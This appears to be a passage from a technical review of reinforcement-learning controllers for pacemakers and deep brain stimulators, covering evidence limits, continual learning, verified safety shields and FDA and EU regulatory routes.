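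The Duke sessions are good evidence that an RL policy can control a real implant and reduce stimulation for several minutes without an obvious loss of treatment. They are most informative about symptoms that respond quickly. In two of the four patients, a strong tremor returned within seconds of low stimulation, so even a five-minute session could show that a policy stimulated too little. Much longer tests are needed to measure effects on mood, sleep and walking in everyday life.

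To show a benefit, a trial would have to compare the learned policy with both constant DBS and a simple adaptive rule. Patients could use each controller at home for several weeks, in random order and without knowing which one was active. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* shows that long tests at home are feasible for a rule-based controller.

Four patients are too few to rule out even common harms. If a policy harmed one patient in five, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no harm in four patients. If none of the four were harmed, the 95% upper bound on the share of patients harmed would be 53%. This bound is hypothetical because the Duke patient study doesn't give a count of adverse events.

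The 15 hours include only about 27,000 decisions, which limits what they can show about rare harms. If none of the decisions was harmful and they were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions at about one in 9,000. A stimulator that decides every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day, so this bound would still allow almost five harmful decisions a day.

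Testing a policy with so little evidence is reasonable under supervision, because staff can stop the session or restore constant stimulation. Supervised sessions also exclude many of the situations in which a policy might fail at home, such as a missed dose of medication, a fever or a lost connection to the tablet while the patient is asleep.

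## Can a controller safely keep learning after implantation?

The Duke sessions lasted minutes, but an implant may stay in a patient for more than ten years. Over that time the disease progresses, doctors change the medication, scar tissue forms around the electrodes and an electrode may shift. A frozen policy can therefore end up in situations that nobody tested. A policy that keeps learning could adapt to them, but each update makes it different from the one engineers tested. If learning changes only a few settings, engineers can fix their limits in advance and prove that every value within them is safe. They cannot yet do this for a whole neural network that keeps changing.

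### How much patients change

Behnke, Peach and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Stability of Spatial Distribution and Peak Dynamics of Subthalamic Beta Power*, followed 33 people with Parkinson's disease for up to 44 months after DBS surgery. Beta power rose during the first three months. In half of the brain hemispheres compared, the frequency of the strongest beta peak moved by more than 5 Hz between the first recording and a later one. A shift that large would take the peak out of a fixed 5 Hz window tracked by a stimulator. The signal was steadier later, probably because the brain had recovered from electrode insertion. This is a good reason to wait a few months before training or freezing a policy.

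The treatment changed too. In one patient, the left-side amplitude rose from 1.9 mA at three months to 4 mA at two years, and doctors changed which contacts delivered the current. A policy capped at the three-month amplitude could not have delivered the later treatment.

Beta power also drifts between clinic visits. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* (Falciglia, Caffi and colleagues, 2025) describes four patients with Newronika's stimulator, which ties the current to beta power between two thresholds. After every recalibration, beta power drifted away from the thresholds, so patients spent long periods at the minimum or maximum current. One patient went 140 days before the next reprogramming visit. The researchers trained a network to predict each patient's daily spread of beta power up to six days ahead. They suggest letting the existing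 rule keep adjusting the current from minute to minute while a neurologist uses the predictions to reset the thresholds, perhaps daily. So far they have tested only the predictions, not the recalibration.

Medication can change more abruptly. *Adaptive vs. Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024) describes a patient who stopped all dopaminergic drugs, the main medication for Parkinson's disease, after nine months of mostly adaptive stimulation. A policy trained only on recordings from medicated patients would have no training data from the unmedicated state.

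### What a cardiac device could explore

*Strategies and Considerations for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Programming Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Komp, Boggaram and colleagues, 2025) reviews four conditions in which an implant might explore new settings in a patient.

| Condition | What could vary | Outcome to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate rises too little with exercise | Sensitivity to movement, size of the rate increase, peak rate | Fatigue, perceived exertion |
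| Heart failure with poor filling | Pacing rate | Breathlessness on exertion |
| Heart failure with uncoordinated ventricles | Timing between the chambers | Symptoms, hospital admission, death |
| Dangerous fast rhythms in the ventricles | Fast pacing before a shock | End of the rhythm, death |

Heart failure with poor filling is a good case for individual learning because two trials of faster pacing had different results. Patients in one had a better quality of life, but patients in the other did not use more oxygen during exercise. One explanation is that only some patients benefit from a faster rate.

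Most of these outcomes make poor rewards for a single device. It cannot learn by trial and error from death, which happens only once per patient. It would need a proxy such as daily movement, which can mislead. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues give the example of a device that learns to prevent lightheadedness by pacing so fast that the patient gets chest pain. They expect engineers to keep checking and refining the reward, which is much harder once thousands of patients have the device.

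The review is less specific about limits. It gives 10 and 200 beats a minute as examples of rates that a shield should rule out, but no safe range between them. Its most precise limits come from Dole and colleagues' simulated pacemaker. The paced AV interval may not be shorter than the patient's most recent natural one, or longer than a fixed maximum. If these are 180 and 250 milliseconds, the device can try intervals between them. But if the patient's heart block becomes complete, there are no new natural intervals to measure, so the lower limit stays at the last one, however old it is.

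Manufacturers now change a pacemaker's built-in algorithm between versions, and clinicians change its settings at follow-up visits. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues write that reinforcement learning would bypass both steps. They do not propose a limit on how fast the algorithm could change or say who would approve that limit, so a manufacturer would have to decide both before a trial.

### How fast to explore

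One way to control how quickly a device tries new settings comes from robotics. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) describes a method that tunes a machine's settings while keeping safety limits separate from the performance goal. The basic idea is to try a new setting only if earlier measurements imply that it is safe. Suppose a stimulator's side-effect score is 2 at 2.0 mA, the highest acceptable score is 5, and the score can rise by at most 10 points per milliamp. The device may then try up to 2.3 mA. If the score there is 3, it may go up to 2.5 mA.

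This reasoning fails when harm appears suddenly. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (2025) warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. The safe limits also differ between patients, and setting a separate range for each parameter may not capture them. In simulations, standard optimization methods tested the edges of the permitted range too often. In a patient, this would concentrate trials near the limits, where the harm is greatest if those limits are wrong.

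The pace of learning also depends on how soon a treatment's effect shows. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* (2025), an algorithm changed the stimulation amplitude after each trial of a reaction-time task and found a useful amplitude in all six rats. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in psychiatric deep brain stimulation for people, weeks pass between changes in settings and doctors rely on patients' noisy self-reports. An implant that changed its settings daily could not identify which change had improved a patient's mood.

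### A search that takes under two minutes

The bandit algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, called T3P, chooses among 31 settings: six frequencies from 55 to 180 Hz, each at five amplitudes, plus no stimulation. It tries every setting for one second and calculates

reward = −0.7 × beta power + 0.1 × time without current − 0.2 × current

with each quantity scaled to between 0 and 1. It then discards the six worst settings. Over the next eight rounds it mostly uses the best one, but sometimes picks another at random. The chance of a random pick starts at 20% and falls to zero. After these 39 rounds, the algorithm keeps the winning setting until a timer runs out or beta power changes markedly, and then it searches again.

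The team tested T3P on a computational model of the basal ganglia and thalamus. It nearly always settled on 155 Hz and 1,000 µA/cm².

| Condition in the model | Beta power | Stimulation power |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy brain | 348,000 | – |
| Parkinson's disease, untreated | 896,000 | – |
| Fixed stimulation (130 Hz, 2,500 µA/cm²) | 361,000 | 492 |
| Deep RL | 336,000 | 341 |
| T3P, after its search | 190,000 | 216 |

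The comparison somewhat favours T3P because the deep-RL results come from *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation*, whose policy was rewarded for reducing a different brain signal. T3P reduced beta power to little more than half the healthy level. It was rewarded for this, even though beta activity has a normal role in movement. T3P also ends on a fixed setting, so a clinician could program the same two numbers by hand. The result therefore supports using a lower amplitude in this model more than it supports continued learning.

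The main safety concern is the search. T3P tries the highest amplitude, five times the one it settles on, before it has any information about the patient. Discarding a bad setting afterwards doesn't protect the patient from its first trial. There are only 31 settings, so a clinician could easily remove the risky ones beforehand. The patient can also reject a setting later, and in a simulated example T3P then settled on the next best one within 36 rounds. But each setting is tested for only one second, which is too short to reveal a slow effect on walking or mood.

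Gupta and colleagues ran T3P on two small commercial chips, where a search took 43 to 94 seconds. The chips drew 82 to 352 milliwatts, compared with 2.5 milliwatts for the Summit RC+S implant used at Duke. T3P is therefore far from ready to run on an implant's battery, though Gupta and colleagues claim it is efficient enough. Much of the computation is calculating beta power from 100,000 samples a second, and a lower sampling rate might reduce it. One search on the slower chip at its lowest speed takes about 9 joules, as much as a one-milliwatt device would use in two and a half hours. Occasional searches could be practical if the chip slept between them and a simpler circuit monitored for changes.

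### Two earlier learning controllers

Neither of the 2025 controllers has learned in a patient either.

| | T3P | Sample-efficient controller | In-vivo training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | One of 31 settings each second | Pulse or no pulse every 2 ms | Frequency and amplitude every 100 ms |
| Simulated brain activity used for learning | 39 seconds | 9 seconds | Up to 8 minutes |
| Simulated regions | Basal ganglia, thalamus | Cortex, basal ganglia, thalamus | Basal ganglia, thalamus |
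| Simulated change | Patient rejects a setting | New random seed | None |

The nine seconds in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* consist of 150 episodes of 60 milliseconds. The controller learns faster than a standard deep-RL method partly because a second network predicts the reward. But each episode covers only about one or two cycles of a beta rhythm, and Gupta and colleagues found that recordings under 500 milliseconds were too short to distinguish good settings from bad ones in their model. The paper simulates disease progression by changing the random seed, which is a poor substitute for steady worsening. Even after compression, the controller takes up 33 megabytes, about 64 times the working memory of the smaller chip that ran T3P.

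*In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a policy that uses only signals measurable in living tissue. In simulation, the policy kept its main disease signal 7.35% lower than fixed stimulation did and used 31% less power. Its developers have not yet tested continued training in a patient, or any limits on that training. Gupta and colleagues could not train this network on their chips.

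### Discarding models that don't fit

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes a way for a controller to learn about a changing environment while keeping a proof of safety. Before use, engineers prepare several candidate models, each with its own control rules and a computer-checked safety proof. When they alter a model, for example by adding sensor noise, they alter its proof to match, which the paper calls a verification-preserving model update. During use, the controller may take only actions that are safe in every remaining model. After each action, it discards any model that the result contradicts.

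In the brain-signal example from the section on proofs, a correction u changes a deviation x to x − ku. Suppose k, the strength of the patient's response, could be 1, 3 or 5, and the deviation must stay between −3 and 3. At a deviation of 2, the largest correction that is safe in all three models is 1. The controller applies 0.5, and the models predict new deviations of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. If the device measures 0.5, only k = 3 remains possible. The largest safe correction is now 1.17, whereas it would be 0.7 if k could still be 5. Learning therefore lets the controller make larger corrections safely, and one version of the method chooses safe actions that help tell the models apart.

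The safety proof requires at least one of the candidate models to be accurate. If the device measures a deviation of 1, none of the three models fits and the proof no longer applies. The published algorithm has no fallback for this case. Read literally, it would permit every action, because no model would remain to rule any out. An implant would need an extra rule that switches to a trusted controller as soon as the last model fails.

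If the patient's response later drifts from 3 up to 5, the controller will already have discarded the correct model. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when a simulated car moves on to a new task. An implant could do the same at regular intervals, but it would become more cautious again each time. They tested the method only in simulated driving, where it avoided all collisions in one test, while their earlier method had 204 over 1,000 training episodes. Because of the computing involved, they recommend preparing the models and proofs at design time, which suits an implant with little power to spare.

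### Three ways to manage change

The simplest choice is to freeze the policy and review it at clinic visits. Everyone then knows which version is running, and a clinician can notice a fall, a new drug or a change in mood that the implant cannot measure. The steadier beta signal after the first few months also supports this approach. Its weakness is the long interval between visits, during which patients in the study by Falciglia and colleagues drifted away from their thresholds.

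An implant can keep learning inside a verified envelope, which is a set of limits on its actions proven to meet the safety requirements. The pacing shield of Dole and colleagues is one example. As long as the requirements and the heart model still apply, the proof holds whatever the policy learns, so engineers don't have to repeat it after each update. Treatment can still get worse inside the envelope, so the device should keep the last approved policy and return to it if results decline. Individual learning also makes evidence harder to collect, because after a year 10,000 patients could have 10,000 different policies, each tested in one person.

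The third option is to retrain centrally, verify the new policy and send it to patients as an update. A manufacturer can pool recordings of rare rhythms that no single implant would encounter often enough to learn from, and run proofs that take weeks. Every patient then has the same tested version, so data from all of them can be combined to evaluate it. However, the process is slow, and a fault that the tests miss could reach everyone at once. Releasing the update to a few patients first would limit the damage, and so would running the new policy alongside the old one without letting it deliver pulses.

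Whichever option a manufacturer picks, the checks it has to repeat depend on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that can remain valid | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | Proof of an independent shield | Proofs about the network, simulations, patient tests |
| A limit in the shield | Tests of the sensing circuits | Shield calculation, tests of shield and policy together |
| Patient's response | Proofs whose models still cover it | All other proofs and simulations |
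| Chip or number format | Medical reasons for the limits | Rounding, timing and hardware tests |
| Electrode position | Proofs that assume correct sensing | Sensing, capture and the patient's own limits |

A pacemaker that learns one AV interval within proven limits is a reasonable candidate for a supervised trial, because the result of each pace is visible almost immediately. Changes to the rest of its policy are better left to central retraining. For deep brain stimulation, a clinician could approve a short list of settings and let the implant choose among them between visits. There is no comparable safety case yet for a neural network that updates its own weights while controlling stimulation, because nobody has shown how to verify each new version before it delivers a pulse.

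## What do regulators require, and how could this evidence meet it?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a separate approval route for learned controllers. Like any maker of a high-risk implant, the manufacturer must provide clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks, and records of a controlled development process. Neither system requires a formal proof. A manufacturer can submit one, but must fit it into standards written for software that people design piece by piece.

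### The American route

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. A device is in Class III if lighter controls would not give enough assurance of its safety and effectiveness, and it sustains life, is important for preventing serious impairment, or could pose an unreasonable risk. Implanted pacemakers and deep brain stimulators are Class III devices. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, in which FDA reviews the manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer needs an investigational device exemption before testing an unapproved implant in patients.

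The legal test is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, as defined in federal regulations. A device is safe enough if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. Controlled trials count as valid evidence, and well-documented case histories can too, but isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not.

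A proof that a pacemaker never paces too early addresses one risk but does not show that the device benefits patients. FDA considers the alternatives when it weighs a device's benefits against its risks, although the law does not require a new device to outperform existing ones. A pacemaker with a learned controller that worked only as well as an ordinary one would therefore offer little extra benefit to offset the risks that learning adds.

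### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts all active implants in its Class III. The manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices, because no European agency approves implants. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, examines the technical documentation and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. Implants normally need a clinical investigation, with exceptions such as modified versions of the manufacturer's own device. For a new Class III implant, the notified body may also have to consult an independent expert panel.

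The regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and its development to follow the state of the art in life-cycle management, risk management, verification and validation. A frozen policy can easily meet the repeatability requirement, because the same input always gives the same pulse. A policy that keeps learning may respond differently to the same heartbeat in March and in June, so its manufacturer would have to explain which parts of its behavior are repeatable.

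### Three standards written for readable software

Manufacturers usually use international standards to show that they meet these laws. Three matter most here.

| Standard | Edition | Does it cover implants? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304, software life cycle | 2006, amended 2015 | Yes, including software built into the device |
| ISO 14971, risk management | 2019 | Yes |
| IEC 60601-1-10, physiologic closed-loop control | Edition 1.2, 2020 | Its parent standard excludes the implanted parts, which have their own series, ISO 14708 |

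IEC 62304 first classifies software by the harm its failure could cause. Pacing software is in the highest class, C, because a failure could kill. The development team then writes requirements, divides the software into units, verifies each unit, combines the units and tests the whole system. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps and adds that the team records every known defect at release, with a reason for leaving it in, and assesses the risk of every later change. The paper, written in September 2026, still uses the amended 2006 edition of the standard.

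A trained network fits badly into this scheme because its code is only a short loop that multiplies and adds. A single test input can run every line, so 100% code coverage reveals almost nothing about when the device will pace. The pacing decisions depend on the weights, and an auditor can't identify which weights implement "pace at the end of the V-V interval". The manufacturer could treat the whole network as one unit, but that unit would still need acceptance criteria, and an average score is a poor criterion.

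ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers list the hazards, estimate and reduce each risk, evaluate the remaining risk and keep collecting information after sale. They should prefer a safer design to a protective feature, and a protective feature to a warning. The probability is hard to estimate for a learned controller because nobody can read a network's failure rate off its weights. If manufacturers can't estimate a probability, the standard requires them to judge the risk from the possible consequences. When they classify software under IEC 62304, they must assume that it will fail.

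A shield must be extremely reliable if engineers assume that the policy might propose a badly timed pulse at every heartbeat. Suppose one such pulse in 100 triggers a dangerous rhythm, and the manufacturer accepts one such event in 10,000 patient-years. A patient's heart beats about 36.5 million times a year, so the shield can let through only one bad pulse in about 3.7 billion. If engineers could show that the policy proposes a bad pulse only once in 1,000 beats, the shield could let through about one in 3.7 million of those. The second calculation holds only if the policy and the shield fail independently, and a heartbeat that the device doesn't detect could cause both to fail.

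IEC 60601-1-10, which covers control, requires designers to characterise how the patient responds, list the disturbances that could upset the control loop, and specify measures such as settling time (how long the signal takes to stay near its target) and overshoot (how far it goes past the target). These measures suit a brain stimulator that holds beta power near a target better than they suit a pacemaker, which has to respond correctly to individual events. The standard doesn't require a readable control rule, but the analysis it requires is much easier with one. In RL, the designer's only characterisation of the patient's response may be the simulator used to train the policy.

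### FDA's advice on closed-loop control

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends both IEC 60601-1-10 and ISO 14971. This guidance is final but not binding. Parts of it may apply to pacemakers and neurostimulators, but FDA warns that these implants may raise issues the guidance does not cover, such as long-term use.

Most of the guidance's examples are hospital machines, such as ventilators and anaesthesia systems, with a clinician nearby. Under the guidance, nothing should stop the user from taking over safely when the device enters a fallback mode. A pacemaker patient who is about to faint can't take over, so an implant's fallback has to work without help.

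Many of the recommendations fit learned controllers well. FDA suggests limits on the energy or drug delivered, how fast delivery changes, and the running total, including any dose the body has not yet responded to. That last limit would address insulin stacking. FDA also suggests warning the user if delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. Such a warning could reveal a brain stimulator whose faulty policy constantly commands more current than the firmware allows.

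The guidance on testing is harder to meet. Manufacturers should verify the device's response in normal and foreseeable worst-case conditions, which can include showing that it meets its specifications across all combinations of adjustable settings. Ten settings with ten values each give 10 billion combinations. Jiang and colleagues' 2012 pacemaker proof covered only one combination of timer values. The patient model used for evaluation should also generally differ from the one used for design, and many of the simulated RL studies would fail this test.

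The guidance states that it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it briefly lists what manufacturers should provide. They should describe the network, its training and its data, and explain how the patients and methods behind the data represent the intended use. A manufacturer describing the learned pacemaker of Komp and colleagues would have to disclose that no patients were involved. FDA advises manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan of a learned controller with the agency before they apply.

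Formal proof fits the guidance's category of "analytical assessments", which are mathematical analyses of a device's performance and stability. The manufacturer should explain why the method applies, how its simplifying assumptions limit the results, and how safety features and fallback modes compensate for those limits. The manufacturer could present a barrier certificate here, along with the range of patients it covers and the fallback for anyone outside that range.

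### Advice on AI and on planned changes

FDA has been slower to settle its advice on AI. It published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* as a draft in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, reported that the 67-page draft covers a device from design through to use by patients. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, FDA asks in the draft for a description of the device, validation of its performance, a risk management plan and labelling that explains what the AI can't do. FDA put the final version only on its second-tier list of guidance priorities for fiscal year 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is a top priority for fiscal year 2027. It was still a draft in early October 2026.

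The guidance on predetermined change control plans is more useful to a manufacturer that wants to update a policy. FDA must normally review any change that affects the safety or effectiveness of an approved Class III device. Under a law passed in December 2022, FDA can instead approve a plan for specific changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan.

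FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and issued a new version on 18 August 2025. National Law Review calls only the later version final, which makes the guidance look newer than it is. A plan sets out what will change and how the manufacturer will assess each change, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It must also assess the benefits and risks of the changes.

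The guidance allows automatic changes and changes that differ between patients, so it does not rule out continuous learning. But a plan has to name specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. A plan could let a pacemaker adjust one patient's AV interval between 180 and 250 milliseconds, with a proof that every value in that range keeps pacing within the rate limits. Writing a plan for a network that changes all its weights would be much harder.

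FDA's newest statement on AI is a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which FDA (2026) announced on 18 August. It mentions that such devices may keep adjusting after deployment, but National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The paper also wouldn't cover an RL pacing policy, which isn't generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) describes one approach the agency is considering, which is to assess these devices somewhat as examiners assess doctors, with structured tests instead of tests of every possible scenario. That would be a poor model for a pacemaker, which has to act within a second and can't stop to ask a colleague about an unfamiliar case as a doctor can.

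Mondaq also notes that the paper does not use FDA's earlier distinction between "locked" algorithms, such as a frozen policy, and "adaptive" ones, such as a policy that keeps learning. It is therefore unclear how much weight FDA will give that distinction in future.

### The EU AI Act

In Europe, an implant with a learned controller will also have to meet the AI Act. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a product under certain EU laws, including the Medical Device Regulation, and if an outside body has to assess that product. An implant with an RL policy meets both conditions. The Act still applies if the policy is frozen, because its definition of AI includes systems that stop learning before use.

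The Act requires risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and robustness. Much of this overlaps with the device rules, and the same notified body can check both. Human oversight is awkward for an implant because the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. A pacemaker would have to do this by switching from the policy to the standard timers.

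The Act addresses continuous learning more directly than FDA's closed-loop guidance. If a manufacturer describes a change in advance and the notified body assesses it as part of the original application, the change is not a substantial modification and needs no new assessment under the Act. This resembles an American change control plan. Developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs from a system that keeps learning will influence its later decisions.

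The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as implants. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation still applies in full, so the delay does not give a pacemaker with a learned controller an easier route to market.

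### Fitting proof into the software life cycle

In a September 2026 proposal, Malhotra and colleagues map formal methods onto the clauses of IEC 62304 and argue that proof can extend the process a manufacturer already follows. The proposal concerns artificial organs in general and does not discuss trained networks. Its steps would apply to a pacemaker with a shield and a learned policy as follows.

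| Stage | Proposed addition | For the shield | For the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | List the properties to prove and their assumptions | Timing rules | Few properties beyond output limits |
| Units | Prove that the code is correct for all inputs | Feasible for a small lookup table | Covers the arithmetic, not the choice of weights |
| Integration | Check every path through a model of the design | Shield, timers and fallback together | Assume it may request any action |
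| System | Add a model of the patient and prove deadlines | Depends on the heart model | Usually too large to include exactly |
| Release | List unproven properties as remaining risks | A short list | A long one |
| Change | Repeat only the proofs that a change breaks | Survives new weights | Repeat every proof about the network |
| In use | Monitor assumptions that nobody could prove | Sensing and capture | Unusual inputs, frequent blocked actions |

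The integration entry makes the mapping workable because the shield's proof does not depend on the network. An auditor can therefore examine the shield as a small, readable component with requirements, units and tests, as IEC 62304 expects.

Several of the paper's authors have a commercial interest in its conclusion. They include the chief executive and chief technology officer of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, and the co-founders of a team called Assurea. Others work for the medical manufacturers Fresenius and Baxter. The paper describes no device that went through the proposed process and gives no costs for one. It says at one point that proof leaves "nothing to chance", but later, more carefully, names three remaining gaps: properties nobody stated, assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and possible mismatches between the model and the real software.

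The evidence for formal proof comes from other industries. On Line 14 of the Paris metro, proof replaced unit testing entirely, and the developers report no faults since the line opened in 1998. For a system that advises whether a helicopter can land on a moving ship, engineers completed roughly 150 proofs about the specification and 9,000 about the code, and found proof more efficient than testing at catching faults. In the control software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis found five timing faults before launch, but a fault of the same kind later interrupted the mission. These are respectable precedents for a shield or a set of timers, though none involves a patient's body or a learned policy.

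Malhotra and colleagues give one example of a regulator accepting proof, from nuclear power. Engineers at the Darlington power station in Ontario wrote the reactor shutdown software as precise tables and used a theorem prover to confirm that the design matched them. Malhotra and colleagues cite no medical device that a regulator approved based on a proof, but there may be unpublished cases, because most of what a manufacturer submits to FDA is confidential. FDA has taken part in research on formal models of infusion pumps, but that is different from accepting a proof in an application.

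### An assurance case for a shielded pacemaker

A manufacturer still has to combine the proofs, tests and trials into one argument. An assurance case does this by dividing a main claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and assumptions. Bagheri and colleagues note that the FDA has suggested including such cases in applications. Their 2022 template for medical devices that use machine learning is a useful starting point.

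One branch of the argument for a body-worn insulin controller is that dosing is safe if the glucose predictions are accurate. The other is that the predictor is good enough. The template also marks where an argument depends on whether the device is for one patient or a whole population. It leaves one branch undeveloped, the claim that the network remains safe once it is integrated into the device.

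Their list of requirements also shows that a safety case can fail before anyone examines the evidence, because a requirement is too strict. The list requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times. None of the controllers described earlier achieved that even in simulation, so no one could honestly argue that any of them meets the requirement. Requirements need to be strict enough to protect the patient but still possible to meet.

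The template builds on AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. A later version, AMLAS-RL (2025), adapts it to reinforcement learning and uses a wheeled vehicle as its example. AMLAS-RL fits a pacing policy more closely than AMLAS does, but it provides no medical evidence.

The safety argument for a shielded pacemaker need not assume that the learned component is accurate. An example is a device like the one Dole and colleagues simulated, with a frozen policy that can pace the ventricle earlier, a shield that enforces the timing rules, and standard timers underneath. The main claim might be that this pacemaker is acceptably safe in everyday use for adults with intermittent AV block.

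| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The timing rules cover the known dangers | Hazard analysis, cardiologists' review of recordings, planted errors | The device can sense every signal the rules need |
| The shield enforces the rules whatever the policy requests | Proof over all sequences in the heart model | The model allows every sequence a patient can produce |
| The chip runs that shield on time | Proofs about the code, check of every table entry, hardware tests | The clock and processor work as specified |
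| The device detects heartbeats correctly | Tests with recorded signals, experience with similar pacemakers | The electrode stays in place |
| The device remains safe if the policy fails | Verified timers, deliberately induced faults | The device notices the failure |
| The policy's permitted choices do not harm patients | Simulation, then a clinical trial | The trial includes the patients most at risk |

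The last sub-claim has the weakest support. Sensing errors are a serious danger too, but manufacturers have decades of experience with pacemakers that use the same electrodes. Nobody has that experience with the policy. The evidence for it comes from a simple simulated heart with one disorder, and the shield can't help because this sub-claim concerns only choices that the shield allows. A slightly early pace might be comfortable for one patient but reduce the filling of the heart in another. The policy might also pace so early that the ventricle rarely beats by itself, and years of unnecessary ventricular pacing can weaken the heart.

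With the present evidence, the manufacturer couldn't defend the claim about everyday use. It could try to defend a narrower one, that the device is safe enough for a short trial in patients whose hearts can manage without it, with staff watching and the standard timers ready to take over. These conditions would reduce the harm from a bad choice, and the trial would produce the first evidence about the policy in people. The manufacturer would first have to finish the work behind the other five sub-claims.
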